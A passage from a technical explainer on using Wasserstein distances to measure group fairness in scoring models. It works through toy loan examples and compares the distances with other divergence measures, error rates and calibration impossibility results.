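For groups A and B, the choice of p hardly matters. The squared distances are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.09, and their average is 0.07625. W2 is the square root of that average, 0.276, which is almost the same as W1. W-infinity is 0.30. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, describe W1 as the average absolute gap across ranks, W2 as the root-mean-square gap and W-infinity as a limit on the gap at every rank. The distance never falls as p rises, and all three are equal when the gap is the same at every rank.

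W1, W2 and W-infinity give different values when a few people account for most of the difference between groups. In the imaginary groups C and D from the previous section, the gap is 0 at eight of the ten ranks, 0.25 at one and 0.05 at another. W1 is 0.03, W2 is 0.081 and W-infinity is 0.25. Adding 0.2 to all of C's scores, which equalised the selection rates at 0.5, raises W1 sixfold to 0.18 and W2 to 0.186. But W-infinity falls to 0.20, because the largest gap has shrunk while the eight ranks that had no gap now have one. An auditor using W-infinity would therefore conclude that the change had reduced the disparity, while an auditor using W1 would conclude that it had increased it.

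W1, W2 and W-infinity differ most when the output is a yes or a no. If 30% of one group and 40% of another get a yes, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, people of equal rank in the two groups differ by 1 at a tenth of the ranks. W1 is still the gap in selection rates, 0.10, but W2 is the square root of 0.10, about 0.32, and W-infinity is 1, as it would be for any difference in the rates. W-infinity is therefore useless for yes-or-no decisions, though a regulator might want it for interest rates or salaries, where it is the largest difference between people of equal rank in the two groups.

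The equal-rank coupling also shows why W1 can exceed the gap in mean scores. To turn A into B, the lower half of A moves down by an average of 0.275 and the upper half moves up by the same amount, so the movements cancel in the means but not in W1. De Angelis and Gray point out that if the groups' score ranges don't overlap, every coupling moves scores the same average distance, so the gap in means gives W1 without pairing scores.

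Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that p is usually 1 or 2 in the fairness literature. They use W1 for credit scoring, while *Everything is Relative* and *OT-FairBoost* use W2. W1 is the natural choice for comparison with selection rates because it alone equals the gap in selection rates averaged over cut-offs. W2 suits models that predict an amount and use squared error.

### Other ways to compare two distributions

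Fairness researchers also use several other measures of the difference between distributions. The table compares two of them with the Wasserstein distances.

| Groups | W1 | W2 | W-infinity | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A, and A with 0.01 added to every score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.03 | 0.081 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
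| C with 0.2 added to every score, and D | 0.18 | 0.186 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of scores. All of A and none of B score 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 or 0.60, so the total variation is 1, the highest possible value. But it would also be 1 if every score in B were only 0.01 above its partner in A. Wu writes that total variation "ignores the geometry", meaning how far the scores would have to move. It measures how well a person's score identifies their group. When it is 1, anyone who knows the two distributions can tell an applicant's group from their score.

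Han and colleagues use couplings to connect W1 with total variation. If a pair counts as 1 when its two scores differ and 0 when they are identical, the smallest average that any coupling can achieve equals the total variation. They proposed total variation alongside W1, calling it ABPC and measuring it on a scale from 0 to 2. In their results for race on the Adult data, the penalty on mean scores almost halved W1 but lowered total variation only from 32.3 to 31.1 points on the usual scale. The penalty brought the groups' scores closer together without making them overlap much more.

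The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the distribution functions, which for scores is the largest gap in selection rates that any shared cut-off could produce. For A and B it is 0.50. When scores run from 0 to 1, it cannot be smaller than W1, because W1 is the average of the same gaps. Unlike an average, it limits the gap even if a bank chooses the worst cut-off, but it ignores how wide the range of bad cut-offs is. If everyone in one group scored 0.50 and everyone in the other scored 0.51, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would be 1 and W1 would be 0.01. It is easy to report both. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) does so for systems that estimate where a person is looking, and compares the groups' distributions of errors instead of scores.

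The Kullback-Leibler divergence is based on the ratio between how common each score is in one group and how common it is in the other. It is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the members of the first group. If someone in A has a score that nobody in B has, the calculation divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, as in every row of the table. It also changes depending on which group comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite by comparing each group with a mixture of the two, but it has the same maximum value for any two groups with no scores in common, whether they are 0.01 apart or 0.90. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance largely for this reason, since two samples of scores with many decimal places rarely share any values.

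Sorting the scores into bands first can make the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, but its value then depends on the choice of bands. With four bands, each 0.25 wide, A and B have no band in common, so the divergence is still infinite. With two bands that meet at 0.5, each band contains half of each group, so the divergence and the total variation are both zero.

The Wasserstein distance can also understate differences that occur within narrow bands of scores. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) gives the example of one group whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another whose density rises and falls around the same level in k regular waves. W1 between them is 1/(2πk), so with ten waves it is only 0.016, while total variation is 0.32 however many waves there are. W1 is the more relevant measure for a bank with a single cut-off, because with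 ten waves no cut-off produces a gap in selection rates of more than 3.2 points. It would be misleading for a bank that treated narrow bands of scores differently.

Other measures, such as the energy distance, also account for how far apart scores are. Ramdas and colleagues define the energy distance as twice the average distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, minus the average distance within each group. For A and B this is 2 × 0.35 − 0.0875 − 0.375 = 0.2375. Calculating it doesn't require finding an optimal coupling, which saves little computation for single scores but a great deal when people have many features.

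### More than two groups

Suppose a third group, E, has scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The W1 distances are 0.275 between A and B, 0.20 between B and E, and 0.075 between A and E. There are several ways to turn these three distances into one number.

Wang and colleagues limit the largest distance between any pair, which here is 0.275. Han and colleagues average over the pairs, which gives 0.183. The average can be small even when one group differs from all the others. If nine groups had identical distributions and a tenth were 0.275 away from them, only nine of the 45 pairs would differ, so the average would be 0.055 while the largest distance would still be 0.275. But the largest distance doesn't show whether one group differs from the rest or half of them do.

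Another option is to measure each group's distance from a barycentre, the single distribution with the smallest weighted total distance to all the groups. At each rank, the barycentre's score is the weighted median of the groups' scores for W1 and the weighted mean for W2. If A, B and E have equal weight, the W1 barycentre is E's distribution, because E's score is the middle one at every rank. The distances from it are 0.075 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for E, an average of 0.092. Developers also use barycentres as targets when they adjust scores.

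With many groups, using a barycentre means calculating fewer distances, since eight groups have 28 pairs but only eight distances from the barycentre. The distance between two groups cannot exceed the sum of their distances from any third distribution, such as the barycentre, and each of n groups belongs to n − 1 pairs. Jiang and colleagues use this to show that, with three groups, the distances between pairs add up to at most twice the total distance from the barycentre. For A, B and E, the sum is 0.55, which equals the limit of 2 × 0.275.

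Jiang and colleagues weight each group by its size, so with two groups of unequal size, the W1 barycentre is the larger group's distribution. A group that makes up 1% of applicants and is 0.275 away from everyone else adds only 0.00275 to the weighted total.

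## Which distributions should be compared, and in which direction?

The Wasserstein distance can be computed between any two lists of numbers, so its meaning for fairness depends on which numbers an auditor chooses. The distance of 0.275 between A and B uses the scores of everyone in each group. An auditor could instead compare the scores of only the people who repaid their loans, or only people with the same income. The auditor could also compare something other than scores, such as how much each person gains or loses, or the tone of the text that a language model writes about each group. A distance of zero means something different in each case.

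### Everyone's scores

The usual choice is to compare the score distribution of everyone in one group with that of everyone in the other. A distance of zero then means strong demographic parity. This suits firms that score people before deciding how to use the scores. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), of the US lender Discover, wrote in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* that financial institutions assess bias before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

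It is better to compare the groups' scores than the data that go into the model, because a large gap in the inputs can produce only a small gap in the scores. If the groups differ by 100 units on one input and the model multiplies that input by 0.001, their scores differ by only 0.1. A small gap in the inputs is better evidence of a small gap in the scores. If changing the inputs by one unit never moves a score by more than K, the distance between the groups' scores is at most K times the distance between their inputs.

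W1 also depends on the scale of the scores. Some lenders use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p. Converting the scores of A and B to log-odds leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so the bank could still make exactly the same decisions, but W1 rises from 0.275 to 1.49. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, because a measure of income inequality ought to change if all incomes double. For outputs with no natural maximum, they suggest dividing the distance by a reference scale, such as twice the standard deviation.

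### People with the same outcome

The distance between two groups' scores ignores outcomes, as demographic parity does. Comparing only people who had the same outcome fixes this, as it does for rates. The true positive rate is the selection rate among repayers, so the gap in true positive rates, averaged over every cut-off, is W1 between the scores of the two groups' repayers.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, call their version of this distributional parity. They choose a rate r, which can be the selection rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate, and compute

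U_r = average of |r_A(t) − r_B(t)| over all cut-offs t from 0 to 1

If U is zero for the true positive rate, the model satisfies equal opportunity at every cut-off. If it is also zero for the false positive rate, the model satisfies equalized odds at every cut-off.

In the loan example, repayers score 0.55 and 0.60 in group A and 0.80 and 0.90 in group B, so the distance between the two groups' repayers is 0.275. The distance between their defaulters is also 0.275.

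These distances equal the one for everybody only by coincidence. Suppose a model gives every repayer 0.8 and every defaulter 0.2 in both groups, and 75% of one group repay but only 25% of the other. Both conditional distances are zero, because repayers have the same score in either group, and so do defaulters. But W1 between the two groups' overall score distributions is 0.30, because half the ranks differ by 0.6. The overall distance depends on both the scores that people with the same outcome receive and the groups' base rates.

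Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and compared two racial groups. The gap in true positive rates averaged 0.219 over all cut-offs and reached 0.430 at the worst one. Jiang and colleagues' method, which gives the groups the same overall distribution of scores, reduced the average gap to 0.028. The method helped much less when they used a different model and compared men and women, lowering the gap from 0.065 to 0.052. It also raised a combined measure of both kinds of error from 0.035 to 0.047, although that increase is not much larger than the variation between runs. Giving groups the same overall distribution of scores therefore does not reliably match the distributions among people with the same outcome.

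Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define the combined measure as the false negative rate plus the false positive rate and compare the groups' totals, so opposite differences can cancel. Suppose one group's false negative rate is 10 points lower and its false positive rate is 10 points higher. That group receives more loans it will repay and more it will not, so the model violates equalized odds on both error rates, yet the totals are equal. On the race data, the combined gap was 0.142, less than the 0.219 gap in the true positive rate alone, so it cannot be the sum of the two gaps. Reporting separate distances for repayers and defaulters is safer.

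Miroshnikov and colleagues' version avoids this problem. It divides people into any set of non-overlapping categories, computes W1 between the groups within each category, and takes a weighted average. If the categories are repayers and defaulters, an average of zero means equalized odds at every cut-off, and gaps can't cancel each other out.

### People with the same income

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imaginary lender that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants.

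| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the example, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan at every income level. The overall rates match only because the women earn more. The Wasserstein distance between men's and women's decisions is zero overall and 0.20 within each income level.

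The model would satisfy conditional demographic parity if scores had the same distribution for men and women within every level of a factor that somebody has declared legitimate, here income. A measure of the violation, which Ghassemi and colleagues call conditional demographic disparity, has to combine the distances at the different levels. The simplest version is a weighted average:

disparity = sum over levels l of w(l) × W1(scores of men at level l, scores of women at level l)

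It is zero only if the distributions match at every level with nonzero weight. In the table above, the weights make no difference because the gap is always 0.20. They could matter if the gap existed only among high earners and nine in ten applicants were men.

| Weight of each income level | Weight of high earners | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every level | 33% | 0.067 |
| Its share of all applicants | 15% | 0.030 |
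| The average of its share among men and its share among women | 35% | 0.070 |

The second weighting gives the smallest number because most applicants are men and few of the men are high earners, although 60% of the women are. Ghassemi and colleagues propose the third weighting as a way to avoid favouring the majority.

The paper also defines a second measure, which matches men to women at the lowest total cost. Matching two people at the same income level costs the distance between men's and women's scores at that level, and matching people at different levels costs infinity. The infinite cost makes the disparity infinite in the paper's example, whatever the approval rates, because 10% of men and 60% of women have high incomes, so some people must be matched across levels. For training models, the paper replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one that grows with the distance between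 levels. The result then partly reflects the groups' different incomes, which no model can change, so an auditor will find the weighted average easier to interpret.

Conditional and overall parity can conflict. If the lender approved women at the same rates as men with the same income, the gap at every income level would close, but 70% of the women and 50% of the men would get loans, opening an overall gap of 20 points.

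Ghassemi and colleagues leave the user to decide which factors are legitimate. An auditor who compares people with equal incomes accepts any difference in incomes between the groups, and whether that is right is part of the wider dispute over whether groups should match at all. The calculation also needs several people from each group at every level of a factor, so the auditor has to divide a continuous factor such as income into bands, and each further factor leaves fewer people in each band.

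### Gains and losses

A score or a decision may be a poor guide to what happens to the person. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, compare the distributions of people's utilities, meaning how much each person gains or loses from a decision. Their method finds the decision that minimises

the largest Wq(utilities in one group, utilities in another)^q over all pairs of groups

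among the decisions whose expected cost is at most V* + ε|V*|, where V* is the lowest cost achievable. With ε = 0.05, for example, the decision-maker accepts costs up to 5% above the minimum. A distance of zero means that gains and losses have the same distribution in every group. If utility can only be 0 or 1, the objective is the largest gap between groups in the share of people who benefit, so this approach also generalises demographic parity.

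Comparing utilities instead of selection rates can reverse which of A and B looks better off. Suppose a borrower's utility is +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal. At a cut-off of 0.3, everyone in A gets a loan and two of the four default, so the utilities are −1, −1, 1 and 1. In B, the bank refuses the two who would default, so the utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The selection rates are 100% and 50%, which makes A look better off, but A's average utility is 0 and B's is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' utilities is also 0.5, and every difference is in B's favour.

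This result depends on how much harm a default is assumed to do. If a default counts as 0, the two groups have the same utilities and the distance is zero. If every loan counts as +1, even one that ends in default, the comparison is demographic parity again and group A is ahead by 0.5. Anyone using this method has to state these values, whereas they stay implicit when comparing selection rates.

When an outcome has units, W1 has the same units. If the outcome is waiting time in minutes, a W1 of ten means that people of equal rank in the two groups have waiting times that differ by ten minutes on average.

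### Predictions against recorded outcomes

Besides comparing one group with another, an auditor can measure the distance between a model's predictions and the recorded outcomes within each group, then check whether that distance is larger for some groups than for others. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes a function based on this idea.

For yes-or-no predictions, W1 is the difference between a group's selection rate and its base rate, so it can be zero even when every prediction is wrong. If a bank approved both defaulters in group A and refused both repayers, the selection rate and base rate would both be 50% and the distance would be zero.

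Scores between 0 and 1 create the opposite problem when outcomes are either 0 or 1. If half of a group repay and the model gives everyone in it 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated but at a distance of 0.5 from the outcomes. In the loan example, the distance is 0.425 for A and 0.15 for B. Most of that difference arises because A's scores are nearer 0.5, and the difference alone is not evidence of bias against A. AIF360's values also shrink towards zero as samples grow, so comparing a large group with a small one can mislead.

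Wasserstein distance makes more sense when the outcomes vary along a scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used it to test how well language models reproduce the opinions of different kinds of people. They described 63 personas to each model by country, sex, age and education, and asked questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about people's beliefs. They then compared the model's answers with those of real respondents who fitted the description. Dividing the Wasserstein distance (W1) by the number of answer options minus one puts the result between 0 and 1.

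The three models came from the United States, Poland and China, and none of them did best on its home country. The largest distance between any model and any country was 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on Chinese respondents. When Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model on the five personas it represented worst, its answers improved for all five. But its worst results, which had been for elderly Americans, were now for elderly Chinese people, and an auditor who had checked only the retrained personas would have missed this.

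Researchers who study survey answers use the Wasserstein distance partly because it treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the options may have a meaningful order without being equally spaced. The study therefore gives equal weight to the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

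Average answers can hide the relevant differences, just as average scores do for A and B. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests how well models predict the ratings that different demographic groups give to possibly offensive texts. In one of its examples, men's ratings cluster in the middle of a five-point scale, while women's are split between the two ends.

### Text about different groups

A model that writes text produces neither a score nor a decision, so there is no cut-off and no selection rate. Auditors first have to turn the text into numbers. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, used sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. They wrote ten templates for each type of bias and filled the gaps with 31 nationalities, or with male and female names and words such as "woman" and "guy". This gave about 300 prompts, which they put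 to five language models. A separate classifier rated the sentiment of each response, and the bias score was

B = 1 − the largest W1 between the sentiment distributions of any two groups

A score of 1 means that the model writes about every group with the same mix of tones. Berrayana and colleagues point out that a model that always returned the same stock reply would also score 1, so they checked the outputs by hand.

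The resulting sentiment ranking of the models differed from two others, one from a multiple-choice test in which a biased model jumps to conclusions about people and one from a language model that judged answers to loaded questions. On gender, flan-t5-xl came first according to the judge and last on sentiment. On nationality, llama-3-1-8b-instruct came last on the multiple-choice test and third on sentiment.

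The nationality result is weak evidence about any one model. With 31 nationalities there are 465 pairs, and ten templates give only about ten prompts per nationality. The largest of 465 distances between such small samples is likely to be large even if the model treats every nationality alike. The gender comparison is more reliable because it has only one pair and far more text for each gender.

More recent work compares the content of advice as well as its tone. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) asked four language models about four transport topics, varying only the description of the person asking. They used 12 descriptions and repeated each question 30 times, which produced 5,760 answers. They had two other language models rate every answer on eight aspects of its content, then averaged the W2 distance between pairs of descriptions. Advice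 on congestion pricing varied most, with an average distance of 1.96. Advice on politically contested topics varied up to 1.6 times as much as advice on driving in bad weather.

The ratio is easier to interpret than the 1.96 because two sets of 30 answers to the same question would also differ. A difference may also be appropriate, since good advice can depend on who is asking.

*Compared to What?* (2026) shows that much of such variation can be unrelated to the group. Swapping a patient's gender changed some of a language model's diagnoses, but so did paraphrasing one sentence alone. In a repeat of an earlier study on race, gender and pain treatment, four of the five significant differences between groups had a significant counterpart when only the wording changed. An auditor who measures the distance between answers about men and women should therefore also measure the distance between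 answers to two wordings of the same question, and treat only the excess as a possible effect of gender.

### Who is ahead

None of these distances has a sign. W1 from A to B equals W1 from B to A, and it would be 0.275 whether everyone in B scored 0.275 more or 0.275 less than their partner in A. An auditor who reports only the distance hasn't said which group the model favours.

Miroshnikov and colleagues divide W1 into two parts according to who is ahead at each rank. They call the part that favours a chosen reference group the positive bias, and the part that favours the other group the negative bias. With A as the reference group:

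positive bias = ∫ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)) du, over the ranks where A scores higher

negative bias = ∫ (Q_B(u) − Q_A(u)) du, over the ranks where B scores higher

The two parts add up to W1. Subtracting the negative bias from the positive bias gives the gap in mean scores.

| Ranks | Score in A | Score in B | Ahead | Contribution to W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | 0.0750 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | A | 0.0625 |
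| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | B | 0.0625 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | 0.0750 |

Relative to A, B loses 0.1375 in the lower ranks and gains 0.1375 in the upper ones. Selection rates give the same split. A has the higher selection rate at cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.45, and its lead over that range also adds up to 0.1375. Miroshnikov and colleagues use W1 mainly because ranks and cut-offs produce the same two parts. The squared distance behind W2 can also be divided into upward and downward movements, but those parts don't correspond to gaps in selection rates.

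Which group a positive value favours depends on what the score predicts. If the model predicts default, a low score is favourable, so the signs have to be reversed.

An auditor who knows W1 and the gap in means can split W1 into the part that favours one group and the part that favours the other, without seeing the scores. The larger part is half the sum of the two figures, and the smaller is half their difference. After Han and colleagues penalised the gap in means on the Adult data, W1 between men and women was 12.86 points and the gap in means was 1.30, so about 7.1 points favoured one sex and 5.8 the other. Before the penalty, the whole 25.93 points favoured one sex.

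*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a study of simulated opinion polls, uses a simpler check. Besides the Wasserstein distance, it reports the gap in means and the difference in spread, which help to tell whether one distribution has shifted or changed shape. A and B have equal means but standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.35, so they differ in shape.

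Combining the split with outcomes explains that shape. All of A's lead comes from its defaulters, who score 0.275 higher on average than B's, and all of B's lead comes from its repayers, who score 0.275 higher on average than A's. The model separates repayers from defaulters by a wide margin in B and a narrow one in A, so cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 cause mistakes only in A.

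## When do the two kinds of measure contradict each other?

At a cut-off of 0.5, groups A and B have equal selection rates and equal error rates, although W1 between their scores is 0.275. Two groups can also get completely different decisions when W1 between their scores is close to zero. Even groups with identical score distributions can have different error rates.

### A small distance and a large gap

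Suppose a bank gives everyone in one group a score of 0.49 and everyone in another a score of 0.51. At a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects the whole first group and approves the whole second, so the gap in selection rates is 100 percentage points, the largest possible. W1 is only 0.02, because it averages the gap over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and the gap is zero except at cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51.

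If the bank has settled on a cutoff of 0.5, the selection rates describe what happens to applicants and W1 is misleading. If the bank approves everyone and uses the scores to set interest rates, a score difference of 0.02 matters little and the 100-point gap in selection rates is misleading.

A result this extreme requires both groups' scores to crowd around the cut-off. The density of a group's scores is the share of the group per unit of the score scale. Scores that run evenly from 0 to 1 have a density of 1, and scores that run evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 have a density of 5 within that range. If the density in at least one group never exceeds C, then

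gap in selection rates at any cut-off ≤ √(2 × C × W1)

To prove the bound, let D be the gap in selection rates at some cut-off, and suppose the group with the limited density has the higher rate. If the bank raises the cut-off by x, that group's selection rate falls by at most C × x, and the other group's rate cannot rise. The gap is therefore at least D − C × x, so it cannot reach zero until x is at least D/C. If the gap is plotted against the cut-off, the area under the curve contains a triangle of height D and base D/C, which has an area of D²/(2C). W1 is the whole area under the curve, so W1 ≥ D²/(2C), which rearranges to the bound. If the group with the limited density has the lower selection rate, the same argument works when the bank lowers the cut-off.

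Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, uses a looser version, 2√(C × W1), which allows gaps about 41% larger.

| Scores of one group | C | Largest possible gap if W1 is 0.02 | W1 that guarantees a gap of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 20 points | 0.005 |
| Evenly over a band 0.2 wide | 5 | 45 points | 0.001 |
| Evenly over a band 0.04 wide | 25 | 100 points | 0.0002 |

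Because the bound grows with the square root of the distance, halving the largest gap it allows requires cutting the distance to a quarter of its value. The bound does not limit the gap when many people share exactly the same score, as they do with the ten levels of COMPAS.

A Wasserstein distance that looks negligible can leave a gap in selection rates that an auditor would care about. In *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) used logistic regression on the Adult census data to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 from five numerical variables, such as age and hours worked. They then moved the men's and women's data in steps towards a common distribution. As W2 fell, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates improved, but it reached 0.8, a common benchmark, only when the squared W2 fell below 0.00225, which means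 a W2 of about 0.047. An auditor who accepted a W2 of 0.05 as close enough to zero would therefore have passed a model that failed the ratio benchmark.

This is probably partly because models select few people on the Adult data. Selection rates of 10% and 8% are only two points apart, but their ratio is already 0.8. The figure of 0.047 is also hard to apply to other models, because the paper describes the scores as estimated probabilities while its formula takes their logarithm.

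### Identical scores and unequal errors

Suppose two groups, G and H, each have 100 applicants. In G, 60 would repay a loan, and in H, 40 would. Within each group, the bank's model ranks every repayer above every defaulter. Each applicant's score is their rank within their group, scaled so that scores run evenly from 0 to 1. Both groups therefore have the same score distribution, so W1 is zero and the selection rates are equal at every cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves the top 50 in each group.

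| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers who get a loan (true positive rate) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Defaulters who get a loan (false positive rate) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Borrowers who repay (predictive value) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Ten people in G who would have repaid get no loan, and ten people in H get loans on which they default. Changing the cut-off only changes which error rates differ between the groups. At 0.4, the bank approves every repayer, along with a third of H's defaulters but none of G's. At 0.6, it approves no defaulters, but it approves all of H's repayers and only two thirds of G's.

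W1 between the two groups' overall scores does not detect this, but W1 between the groups is 0.10 among repayers and 0.10 among defaulters, and H has the higher scores in both cases.

No better model could remove the conflict. A group with base rate p has

selection rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting H's equation from G's gives

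gap in selection rates = (p of G − p of H) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The base rates differ by 0.2, so the gap is zero only if the bank is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer. Its decisions would then contain no information about repayment.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. The bank preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. The selection rates and both error rates are therefore equal across the groups, but the bank could have got the same results by drawing lots. Only 10% of the young workers it preselects repay, the same share as among all young applicants.

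Real decisions satisfy such criteria only approximately. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the argument to that case and prove that in each group

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ difference in base rates

where the "larger gap in error rates" is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. For G and H, the gap in selection rates is 0 and both error gaps are 16.7 points, so the limit is 0.167 ÷ 0.2, or 0.83. The true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by exactly that much in both groups. With equal selection rates, the bank could therefore shrink the error gaps only by telling repayers from defaulters less well. It could, for example, give a random fraction of applicants the same answer whatever their scores.

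### Calibrated scores with different base rates

The rank scores of G and H are not calibrated, since a person with a score of 0.45 is certain to repay if they are in G and certain to default if they are in H. Suppose the bank switches to a less accurate model whose scores are calibrated. Half of G now scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while half of H scores 0.7 and the other half 0.1.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the bank still approves half of each group, so the selection rates are equal. But W1 is now 0.2, because everyone in G scores 0.2 more than the person of the same rank in H. No calibrated score can give a lower W1 for these groups.

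1. W1 is never smaller than the gap in mean scores, because upward and downward movements cancel in the means but not in W1.
2. With calibrated scores, the gap in mean scores is the difference in base rates, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

W1 is also the average gap in selection rates across all cut-offs, so some cut-off must produce a gap of at least 20 points. In this example, the gap is 50 points at cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9.

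Greater accuracy doesn't lower this minimum. A model that gave every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter 0 would have a W1 of 0.2, and so would a model that gave everyone their group's base rate. W1 exceeds 0.2 if G has a higher selection rate than H at some cut-offs and a lower one at others. For example, if the model predicted perfectly in H but gave everyone in G a score of 0.6, both groups' scores would be calibrated and W1 would be 0.52. The extra 0.32 would arise because the model separates repayers from defaulters in H but not in G.

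An auditor who set a limit of 0.1 on the Wasserstein distance between these groups' scores would therefore reject every calibrated model, including a perfect one. To meet the limit, a developer would have to give at least one group scores that are wrong on average.

This conflict is a close relative of the impossibility results of 2016 and 2017, which concern calibration and errors. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. Following the argument of Matsui Smola and Smola, write m1 for the repayers' average score and m0 for the defaulters'. Calibration makes each group's mean equal to its base rate:

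p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0 = p

Subtracting H's equation from G's leaves 0.2 × (m1 − m0) = 0.2, so m1 − m0 must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. When base rates differ, only perfect prediction meets all three conditions. In the calibrated example, repayers average 0.75 in G and 0.625 in H, and defaulters average 0.375 and 0.25.

Chouldechova's result is about decisions. It follows from the definitions of the rates:

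false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − predictive value)/(predictive value) × (true positive rate)

If G and H both had a predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 75%, the false positive rate would have to be 28% in G and 12.5% in H. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. It reports that the two groups' predictive values are nearly equal, but their error rates differ at every cut-off.

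ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposing verdicts on COMPAS, and both could also have found support in an analysis that used distances instead of rates. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* averages the gaps between Black and white defendants over cut-offs, giving more weight to cut-offs where more people score. It counts a low risk of reoffending as the favourable result. The true positive rate differed by 16.1 points on average and the false positive rate by 15.4, and Black defendants had the lower rates at every cut-off. The average calibration gap was 3.4 points, mostly in favour of Black defendants, and was not statistically significant.

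Accuracy does ease the conflict between calibration and errors. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

weighted calibration gap + weighted gaps in average score among people with the same outcome = mean squared error × (G's share of repayers − G's share of defaulters)

In the calibrated example, the mean squared error is 0.15. G makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, so the right-hand side is 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.03. On the left-hand side, the calibration gap is zero. The two groups' average scores differ by 0.125 among repayers and by the same amount among defaulters. Each of these gaps has a weight of 0.12, which is the share of people with that outcome, 0.5, multiplied by 0.6 × 0.4, a measure of how mixed the groups are among them. The left-hand side is therefore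 2 × 0.12 × 0.125 = 0.03.

As the model improves, the mean squared error and the total both fall. A perfect model brings both to zero, but W1 between the groups stays at 0.2. More accurate prediction can thus reconcile calibration with equal errors, but not with equal distributions. In experiments on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin also found that many fairness interventions mostly exchanged one kind of gap for another, and that those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

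The gaps in the identity are signed, so a gap favouring G among repayers can cancel one favouring H among defaulters. A total near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

Impossibility results for yes-or-no outcomes do not always extend to predicted amounts, such as income. Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect model that is calibrated in each group and balanced across groups, even though the groups' mean outcomes differ. The minimum for W1 still applies to predicted amounts, because calibration makes each group's average prediction equal its average outcome.

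### The same decisions on a different scale

Suppose the bank takes the square roots of the scores of A and B and of the cut-off, which changes from 0.5 to 0.71. As with the conversion to log-odds, no decision changes, but this time W1 falls from 0.275 to 0.217.

| Scale | W1 | Mean of A minus mean of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.275 | 0 |
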